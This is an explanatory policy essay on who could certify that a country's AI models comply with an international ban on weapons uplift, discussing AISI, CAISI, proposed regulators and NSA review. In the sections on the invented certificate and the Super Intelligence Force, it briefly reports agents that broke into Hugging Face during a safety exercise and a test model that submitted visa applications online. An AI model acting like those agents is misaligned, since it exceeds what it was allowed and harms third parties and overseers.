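# National AI safety institutes as certifiers of compliance with bans on AI weapons assistance

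## What certifying a state's AI models against a weapons-uplift ban involves

A weapons-uplift ban is a rule, agreed between states, that AI models must not materially help people acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some proposals extend it to serious cyberattacks. Each state would answer for its own developers, and a certifier would have to formally tell the other states that the country's models comply. The obvious candidates for this role are the government-backed institutes that several countries have set up since 2023 to test advanced AI models, although none was created as a certifier. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and an American centre, usually called CAISI, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency.

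Uplift means how much more a person can achieve towards a weapon with a model than with the other tools open to them, such as internet search. A model that recites a textbook gives little uplift to anyone who owns the textbook. One simple way to write it, for a given person attempting a given step towards a weapon, is

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with model and other tools}) - P(\text{success with other tools alone})$$

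Uplift is harder to define than it looks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) defines it as help beyond the person's existing knowledge, so the baseline excludes what they could find with a search engine. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 2 novices in 100 can complete a step from what they already know, 10 in 100 with the internet, and 14 in 100 with the internet and a model. Uplift is 12 percentage points measured against existing knowledge, but 4 measured against internet access. A treaty with a limit of 5 points would therefore ban the model only under FedScoop's definition. Negotiators would also have to specify whether the person is a novice or a trained chemist, and what "materially" means.

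### Whether any such ban exists

No binding weapons-uplift ban appears to be in force in December 2026. The closest are two older treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbid their parties to assist others in making those weapons. Neither contains a test that an AI model could pass or fail. The evidence that no newer ban exists is indirect but fairly strong, because governments and campaigners are still asking for much looser measures.

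The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 was the first international statement on the subject. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed it. According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the signatories were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They agreed to study the risks together but did not prohibit anything.

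In September 2025 campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter urging governments to agree on international prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its signatories include Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The organisers decline to endorse any particular red line, but their examples include a ban on the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines* also lists a ban on bioweapon design among the suggestions. The deadline is weeks away, and governments look likely to miss it, since the most prominent proposal from a head of government aims for November 2027.

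After the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. The two governments also plan a separate channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, but they had not settled which incidents would qualify or what each side would disclose (InfoCom, 2026, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*). Experts told the US broadcaster VOA that incident notices were possible but comprehensive AI governance was unlikely (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). A remark by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in November comes closest to certification. He expected the two countries to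 exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. That exchange would help testers in both countries agree on what counts as a pass, but it would not commit either country to ban anything.

Britain's proposal is wider. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, and the Associated Press (2026) reported that he hopes for signatures at the November 2027 summit. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks; and AI serves the public and stays away from "bad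 actors". A weapons-uplift ban would fit under the last of these, but the text doesn't name any weapon or set a limit. The guardrail on independent experts matters more here, because someone would have to check compliance with a ban. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the institute is expected to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It is unclear whether the United States would sign. It is the home state (the state where a developer has its headquarters) of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the Associated Press noted that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

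### Four different jobs

Testing a model means measuring what it can do, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks that stop users from getting dangerous help. One example is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the American company Scale AI built with CAISI and published in October 2026. FedScoop describes 600 expert-curated questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, which Scale put to roughly 30 leading models. The best models got about 67% right. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway. A certifier would want to know both facts, but neither measures uplift in the sense above, because nobody compared people working with a model against people working without one.

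A tester can report a measurement without judging whether the model complies. The UK government founded its institute on that basis. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says that the institute is "not a regulator", does not aim to designate any system "safe", and leaves release decisions to others.

Regulating a developer means imposing duties on it and punishing breaches. A regulator may never test a model itself; it can demand reports and issue fines based on other people's tests. Some agencies both test and regulate. The US road safety agency, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets the national standards.

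Certifying a model means signing a statement that a particular version met a stated requirement on a stated date. Certification requires a pass mark, which testing alone does not, and it commits the signatory to a verdict that may turn out to be wrong. The certifier does not have to run the tests itself or have the power to block a release.

Certifying to other states that a whole country complies is a much larger task than certifying one model, because every model that the country's developers have and the ban covers must pass. It is also harder for the audience to trust the result, since a foreign government can't sue or complain to a minister as a domestic buyer can, and has to decide whether to believe a rival about evidence it mostly cannot see.

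### An invented certificate

Norland, an imaginary state with three AI developers, is party to an imaginary ban. On 1 March 2028 it certifies to the other parties, in one sentence, that none of its developers has a model that gives prohibited uplift. That sentence depends on six claims.

1. The list of models is complete. Norland counts seven. If the ban covers models that developers use only in-house, those have to be on the list, and there is a good reason to cover them. VOA, citing Reuters, describes how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was meant to be a safety exercise. Harm does not have to wait for a product launch. An eighth, undeclared model could make Norland's certificate false however good its tests were.

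2. The threshold is the one the parties agreed. Norland reads the ban as allowing up to 5 points of uplift for a novice, measured against internet search, on a fixed set of tasks. If another party measures with trained biologists, the two countries' certificates use the same words for different findings.

3. The capability tests found what was there. Testers need a reduced-safeguard version, a copy with the refusals and filters weakened or removed, because otherwise they measure the model's refusals and learn little about its knowledge. American developers frequently hand over such copies, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Even so, a capability test establishes a floor. It shows that the model can do at least this much, and a more skilful tester might have got more out of it. The UK's founding paper conceded in 2023 that evaluations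 may not find the limits of what a model can do.

4. The safeguards hold. Five of Norland's seven models stay under the threshold with their safeguards off. The other two exceed it, and pass only because their safeguards block the dangerous answers. For those two, the certificate is a bet that users will not find a way round. If one of them is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify it, the bet is a bad one, since users can strip the safeguards out. AISI itself is not confident about such protections in general. In a letter that The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes, it wrote in November 2026 that current safety techniques have "significant limitations".

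5. The certificate speaks for a date. Norland's testers finished on 10 February, using that day's versions. A developer that retrains a model on 2 March has a model that nobody has certified. The parties would need an expiry date and a list of changes that trigger a new test.

6. Norland will report failure. If a researcher finds a way past one model's safeguards in June, Norland has to tell the other parties and correct or withdraw the certificate. Without that duty, Norland's silence after March tells them nothing.

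Laboratory testing can address only the claims about capability and safeguards. Listing the models requires the power to make companies declare them, and diplomats have to set the threshold. An institute could therefore be excellent at testing and still have no basis for certifying compliance.

A verdict on a whole country is also less certain than a verdict on one model. Suppose each of Norland's verdicts has a 95% chance of being right. If errors on different models are independent, the chance that all seven verdicts are right is 0.95 to the seventh power, or about 70%. Norland's testers probably used the same methods on every model, so their errors would tend to occur together, and the true figure would be between 70% and 95%. This calculation leaves out the possibility of the eighth model.

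### The bodies that might sign

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A written ministerial statement to Parliament later that month, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), put chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks first among the institute's concerns. The institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it tests leading models before and after release.

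The American centre has had three names. The US government announced plans for an AI Safety Institute on the first day of the Bletchley summit, as BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety 'Bletchley Declaration'* (2023) reported. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, a change that NIST (2025) noted in a staff presentation. Its present name, as given in the title of its NIST page, is *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. FedScoop described the centre as "recently renamed" on 28 October 2026, and the Associated Press used the new name in November. The probable cause is an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September. The order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence"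 in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Nearly everything written about the centre between June 2025 and October 2026 uses CAISI, which is still the handier abbreviation. Under voluntary agreements with developers, the centre runs unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40.

The EU AI Office, created in 2024, is part of the European Commission. It was designed as a regulator that supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, and testing is one of its tools.

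The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, requires companies to register public-facing generative AI services and put them through a security assessment. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing Chinese research bodies that appeared in 2025, acts as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes but has no regulatory role.

Japan launched its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, and much of its output is guidance. Its incident-response framework assumes that AI incidents are inevitable and covers how operators can observe and contain them. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within a state-funded electronics research centre. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Canada launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute, also abbreviated CAISI, in November 2024. *The G7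 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) mentions its partnership with the British institute as one of the few safety measures around that year's summit.

Most of these bodies meet in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, where they compare testing methods. China was not a founding member.

### What a sceptical government would ask

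A rival that received Norland's certificate would first want to know whether the certifier could have refused to issue it. A certifier is independent in this sense if neither ministers nor the developer can change its verdict. CAISI's ties to the White House raise doubts about its independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the White House had recently had the centre's officials report informally to one of its own offices. Some observers think this closeness could bring the centre prominence and money, but neither would reassure Beijing. NIST's page also gives the centre the task of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which are the same governments that would receive its certificates.

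The certifier also needs access to the models that developers actually run, including in-house models and versions with reduced safeguards, and the authority to require that access when a developer is unwilling to give it.

The certifier also has to be able to detect real uplift, which takes knowledge of weapons as well as skill with AI. The UK institute's founding paper argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations touching on national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. This is a good argument for a state certifier, but the sensitivity of that knowledge also means a foreign government could not easily check the certifier's work.

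Last, the certifier must be free to publish bad results. If it can announce passes but must withhold failures, a foreign government cannot tell whether a clean record is real or censored. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. NIST's page does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so the stop either came after that assessment was published or was not total. A Chinese official who saw a Chinese model on the list would conclude that the US publishes its assessments selectively. AISI is in a better position, at least for now. Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to it in the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models, and none credited to CAISI. A certifier must publish its verdict but can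 withhold some details, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a nerve agent would itself be uplift.

It is hard for one institution to meet all these conditions. The people who know most about weapons tend to work in secret, while those freest to publish tend to lack both the secret information and the legal power to demand access to a model. There are therefore five competing answers to who should certify. The first is a technical institute such as AISI, and the second is a new regulator with its own powers. The third is the defence and intelligence agencies, which already have the weapons expertise, and the fourth is private evaluators licensed by the government. The fifth is that no state can certify itself, so the certifier must come from outside the state.

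## The case for certification by a technical institute or a new regulator

Many supporters of certifying AI models through a civilian public body disagree about whether a model's testers should also have the power to stop it. One camp would give legal powers to an existing institute because it already has the staff, the methods and the developers' trust. The other would keep the institute as an adviser and create a regulator to make the decisions. Most of the proposals on both sides concern domestic law, so they would need some adapting to apply to a weapons-uplift ban.

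### Giving the institute legal powers

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, proposes in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* to turn Britain's AISI into a statutory regulator that issues three types of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic unit of computing work) to train, and would have to show how it would manage the risks and shut the system down. Data centres and cloud providers that can run more than 10^17 operations a second would need a compute licence, and would have to check who their customers are. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need the third type, with automatic approval if they add no significant capability. A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

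For a certifier, the compute licence may be the most useful of the three. A data centre at the licensing threshold would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to train one model at the training threshold. The licence would therefore cover facilities much smaller than a developer would want for a leading model. This would help a state show that its list of models is complete, because the regulator would have a record of the places where an undeclared model could run.

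ControlAI's list of prohibited capabilities is less useful because it covers superintelligence, escape from a test environment and AI systems that improve other AI systems, but does not name weapons. But the group's draft law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, requires developers to take precautions against improving an AI system's ability to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and makes ignoring those precautions an offence.

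However, the bill's definition doesn't match uplift. It covers a model that can do the work "independently", which includes cases where a person only carries out the model's instructions. It would therefore cover a model that could lead a novice through every step, but not one that could only help a trained chemist who was directing the work get past one hard step, even if the chemist would have failed without it. The bill also has the Secretary of State write the rules on precautions, whereas the group's other paper has AISI's board set the thresholds.

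In the United States, *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the centre-left think tank Third Way, calls CAISI "an obvious choice" to decide whether a model is safe to release. CAISI would block models with unacceptably high risks and allow the rest. Third Way points out that the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, already contains the bureau that enforces export controls on advanced chips, so the department is used to saying no to companies.

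Senator Maria Cantwell, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was more cautious about who decides in her framework of 7 October 2026. NIST would write measurable standards for AI that could cause catastrophic harm, including cyberattacks and CBRN threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and an independent audit would have to confirm that a model met the standards before its developer released it. Developers would have to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

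This would fix two of CAISI's present weaknesses as a certifier by creating a pass mark and a duty to grant access. It is less clear whose verdict would count, because the framework has no legislative text. A committee aide told Roll Call that the senators would work out the enforcement mechanism as they turned the framework into a bill. The aide also said that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, whereas third-party testers could look for models that deceive their operators (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). If so, CAISI would be least able to work alone on the tests that matter most for a weapons-uplift ban.

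The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that the framework's introduction makes the audit a condition of release, but the later section on auditing doesn't clearly repeat the condition. Cato's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* also argues that companies are usually eager to adopt NIST's standards, which NIST develops with them and which are usually optional. A mandatory role for NIST would undermine that. People who don't share Cato's general dislike of licensing may still worry about how a standards body would change if its advice became law.

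### Leaving the institute as adviser

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, argues for a separate regulator in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. A month earlier, it had questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally AISI and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The developers said they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that each company applies its own safety threshold and judges for itself whether it has met it, according to a summary of the report by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers.

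The MPs admire AISI's work but think it isn't enough. In their view, a developer that cooperates only voluntarily can still withhold a new model from testers until after its release, stay quiet about an incident, or do nothing when a public assessment of its model differs from its own. If AISI measured 9 points of uplift in a model and its developer measured 3, a voluntary arrangement would not oblige the developer to change its plans.

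The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. It was writing about domestic protection, but most of the gaps would also weaken a certificate of compliance.

| Gap the committee identified | Consequence for a certificate |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | There is no pass mark |
| No statutory powers for model access | Testers see only what developers choose to show them |
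| No independent verification of safety claims | The verdict rests on the developer's word |
| Insufficient controls on training, containment and internal deployment | In-house models can stay off the list |
| No safety evidence required before release | A model can reach users before anyone outside the company has tested it |
| No mandatory incident reporting | The state may not learn that its certificate has become false |
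| No powers to restrict or halt deployment | The state can discover a breach but cannot end it |
| Insufficient safeguards for irreversible release | Withdrawing a certificate has no effect on copies that users have already downloaded |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Little direct effect |
| Insufficient protection for whistleblowers | Employees who know about an undeclared model may keep quiet |

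To close the gaps, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. According to SCL, the regulator could require developers to have their safety claims independently checked. It could also halt dangerous training runs and tests, postpone or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Its powers would apply while a developer was still building a system. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment, which would help keep certificates up to date.

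The committee divides the work among three parties. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide what risks society should accept. AISI supplies the technical evidence for those decisions, and the regulator enforces the resulting requirements.

An international ban would change the role of ministers. The treaty would set the limit on uplift, and a minister who could reinterpret that limit could turn a failing model into a passing one without changing the tests, which other governments would notice. Ministers would have to negotiate the limit with the other parties and then give up control over how the regulator applies it. The regulator would be the natural body to sign the certificate, since it could both demand the evidence and act on a bad result.

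The rules for nuclear power, the usual precedent, separate the regulator from those who promote the industry, so they don't settle whether testers and regulators should be in separate bodies.

Separation would also be hard in practice, because a new regulator needs people who can tell a good uplift test from a bad one, and they are scarce. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (Tony Blair Institute, 2024) reports that, as of 2024, the British government had committed £400 million to AISI up to the end of the decade and £10 million to building up existing regulators' AI capabilities. A regulator without its own experts would have to sign whatever AISI gave it, and one that hired AISI's experts would weaken its own adviser. Either way, Britain would struggle to have the new body working by the G20 summit of November 2027.

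Parliament is divided on the design. Two months before the Commons report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) complained that no single body coordinates AI regulation in Britain. As Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor explain in *AI & Human Rights* (2026), the committee, which includes members of both Houses, recommended a statutory AI body that could test new systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. The three, who work for a law firm, doubt that one body could know enough about every sector. That objection is weaker for a weapons-uplift ban, which covers a much narrower subject. In the US, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants testing and enforcement kept together, at least within government. The government would examine every covered developer and impose every binding penalty itself, even if accredited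 private firms later did some of the checking.

### Whether blocking powers make developers less candid

The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, wrote its 2024 paper with people from industry, universities and civil society. They wanted Parliament to put AISI on a statutory footing, at arm's length from ministers but without regulatory powers. They argued that such powers would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body and its productive relationship with industry. Their model was the National Data Guardian, who advises on health data, is independent of the health department by law and issues only guidance. The Information Commissioner's Office holds the enforcement powers.

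The argument has some force because AI testers are unusually dependent on the developers whose models they test. A road safety agency can buy a car from a dealer and crash it, but AISI cannot buy a reduced-safeguard version of a model. It also learns a good deal from what developers volunteer about known weaknesses.

An example with invented numbers shows when the worry is justified. A week before launch, a developer in Norland, the imaginary state of the previous section, finds a prompt that gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The testers cannot block the launch. If the developer tells them about the flaw, it will have to spend £2 million on repairs. If it keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that the flaw comes to light anyway and costs it £20 million in repairs and lost reputation. The expected cost of silence is therefore £4 million, so the developer tells the testers.

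Now suppose Norland lets the testers delay a launch, and a delay costs the developer £30 million. The developer says nothing, because disclosure would cost it £32 million and silence would cost 20% of £50 million, or £10 million.

Norland could respond by fining developers that conceal known flaws. The developer then discloses if

$$C_{\text{disclose}} < p\,(C_{\text{caught}} + F)$$

where *p* is the chance that the flaw comes to light, *C* is the cost of each outcome before any fine, and *F* is the fine. With *p* at 20%, the fine has to exceed £110 million. If better testers and protected whistleblowers raise *p* to 50%, anything above £14 million is enough. So a power to block does make developers less candid if a government adds it alone, and a duty to disclose can repair the damage, more cheaply where detection is good. The calculation leaves out one awkward response. A developer that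 fears a fine for what it knows may stop looking for flaws, which is a reason to require safety evidence before release as well.

Developers would still have reason to withhold information from AISI if a separate regulator held the blocking power. Under the Commons committee's plan, a developer would know that whatever it told AISI could become evidence for a regulator able to stop its launch. The Tony Blair Institute's plan has the same problem, because it would let AISI share information with existing regulators to help them hold developers to account. A legal bar on sharing information between the two bodies would protect confidences, but the regulator would then have to decide without the best evidence. Separation does protect AISI's testing, because AISI would have no earlier verdict of its own to defend when it retested a model, and companies that wanted a different decision would lobby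 the regulator instead.

The evidence is better for the opposite worry, that tests are optional when the tester has no power. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a different Commons committee found in 2024 that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. An interruption to AISI's access in autumn 2026 showed that the arrangement was still fragile. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, argued in 2024 that voluntary testing also affects how evaluations are designed, and that they tend to suit companies better than regulators or the public.

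Evaluators without legal power do not always get candour either. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, and that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. If the two employees are right, a company can restrict what testers hear even when those testers have no legal power over it.

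Some developers have themselves asked for government oversight. In 2026, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the US. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. This is only weak evidence that developers would stay candid under such a regime, since supporting a regulator in general is much easier than admitting a flaw in a product due for release the next week. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal gave far more detail on how federal law would override state laws than on the measurement methods, the thresholds or the assessing institutions.

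An institute can learn a lot from seeing most of the leading models and talking to developers that speak freely, but it can't honestly vouch for the whole country without seeing the rest. Certification therefore requires some body to have the legal power to compel access, even if developers then speak less freely. The Tony Blair Institute objects mainly to an institute that can punish developers, and its objection is much weaker against one that can only insist on seeing their models. The best compromise is probably to give the institute a legal right of access and the regulator the power to stop a model.

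### The British government's position

The Tony Blair Institute wrote its paper in response to 2024 media reports suggesting that the government would make developers' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. ControlAI says that ministers later promised to make AISI a statutory body when they responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of recommendations on growth and adoption.

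By July 2025 the commitment had become unclear. When an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers, the minister, Feryal Clark, replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", according to the UK Parliament record. She neither promised the powers nor ruled them out. Regulation at the point of use makes sense for a bank that uses AI to approve loans, because a financial regulator already oversees the bank. It does little about someone making a nerve agent in a garage, because no regulator oversees that person. The state's best chance to intervene in such a case is earlier, with the AI developer, and the word "most" leaves room for that exception.

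The tone had changed by 30 November 2026, when Andy Burnham told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and announced a Cabinet committee on the subject (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). IBTimes UK reported that he will chair the committee and has offered developers AISI's help in evaluating their models independently. Developers can decline this help, and his guardrail on independent experts leaves open who could compel them to let the experts in. The guardrail would therefore fit a stronger AISI, a separate regulator or the present voluntary system.

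The Commons committee has asked ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency within three months, including an assessment of options for a treaty. It also insists that pursuing an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. If Britain signed a ban on AI weapons assistance in Manchester, it would have to vouch for developers whose models it has no statutory power to inspect.

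## Defence and intelligence agencies as certifiers and as sources of weapons expertise

An institute or civilian regulator can judge uplift only if its testers can recognise a dangerous answer. For some weapons, public knowledge isn't enough, because the details that distinguish a working design from a plausible one that would fail are state secrets. This is the best argument for letting defence and intelligence agencies certify compliance.

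Testers won't build a weapon to find out whether a model's answers would help someone make one, so they have to rely on expert judgment. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about a weapon, and 10 of the answers would help someone build it. A good scientist with no access to secrets might spot 6 of the 10, and wrongly flag 9 of the other 90 because they sound alarming. The scientist would report 15 dangerous answers instead of 10, and still miss 4 of the real ones. A weapons designer who knows what past programmes tried and abandoned should make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

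Outsiders can judge hacking more easily, because a tester can run an attack against a practice computer and see whether it gets in. The agencies' knowledge advantage is therefore greatest for nuclear weapons and smallest for cyberattacks.

The agencies also have guarded buildings, computers cut off from the internet and state-vetted staff. Foreign spies would want to steal a version of a leading model with reduced safeguards, so security matters even when the test questions are public. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, as MeriTalk reported in November 2026.

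### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to design a secret benchmark of how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models have reached it. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before they share it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out any compulsory licence or clearance.

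An abandoned draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary, whose department contains CAISI, to the officials the agencies must consult, but left the decision with the NSA. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026) had cited a report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test models.

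A certifier would want to know which models cross such a threshold, but the order doesn't count crossing it against a model. CISA is supposed to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models, where appropriate, to defend themselves. A weapons-uplift ban would need a similar measurement, but crossing the threshold would count against a model. It would also need measurements for chemistry, biology and nuclear physics, which the order leaves out.

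Open-weight models are another gap. In August the White House told major developers that the voluntary programme would not include them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Certifiers have the most reason to cover these models, because users can remove their safeguards.

Even the American companies that the programme covers may learn little from it. Breaking Defense (2026) reported a complaint from Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, that the NSA labels models using a benchmark developers can't see or contest. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director has authority to both set and apply the standard, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake.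 A foreign government such as China's would find it even harder than an American developer to learn why a model did not cross the threshold.

### A bill to make the review compulsory

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) observed that the order is voluntary in form but still builds significant institutions. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November 2026, would give the NSA's role legal force. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, before a first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally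 have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model.

This is much closer to certification than the June order, because it gives a state agency compulsory access and a say over release, and covers most of the subjects of a weapons-uplift ban. Neither MeriTalk's account nor New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* includes nuclear weapons in the list.

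The NSA is an odd choice, though, because it specialises in codes and computer networks. American expertise in nerve agents and pathogens is mostly in Army, Homeland Security and Energy Department laboratories, so the NSA would have to rely on them, much as CAISI does. In June 2025, Gottheimer was the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025), which may help explain why he picked that agency.

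The deadline is a bigger problem for a certifier. If the NSA doesn't finish in time, the developer may deploy the model anyway. If the agency can complete two reviews a month and developers submit three models, the backlog grows by one model a month. After four months, four models are waiting, which is two months' work, and from then on about a third of models reach the deadline without a finished review. These numbers are invented, but the rule that modified models need a new review makes a queue likely. The default protects companies from a slow bureaucracy, but the imaginary Norland could not honestly list a model that had timed out as compliant.

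The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, so its sponsors will probably have to start again.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump has meanwhile put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy as a whole. On 4 October 2026 he created the Super Intelligence Force under Clayton. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for making recommendations to the President. They should therefore reach him by mid-February 2027. The task force has commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

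The Force's main act so far is a demand that developers report incidents, which is best understood for now as political pressure. After Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, the Force declared that reporting and fixing such incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no details on how anyone would monitor compliance or punish a breach. A few days later, Clayton cited the visa case as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

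The Force could still help a certifier learn that a certificate has become false. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). But the warnings would go to defence and intelligence officials, who would have no duty to pass them to other countries. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) also reports that Trump wants the Force to keep the United States first in AI, a goal that is hard to combine with announcing that an American model breaks a treaty.

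A separate committee will handle compliance with the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September. The companies aim to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and convene the committee by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

### What the civilian institutes already borrow

Civilian institutes already depend on security agencies, which makes the choice between the two less stark. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that AISI works closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) to assess what AI can do in dual-use science. Dstl is part of the Ministry of Defence and studies defences against chemical and biological weapons at Porton Down. AISI also draws on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

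AISI also helps intelligence agencies. In April 2026, the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through AISI, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Anthropic had held the model back from general release because of its hacking abilities. A developer that gives AISI access to its models may therefore also be giving British intelligence access, and a foreign government would take this into account when reading AISI's verdict.

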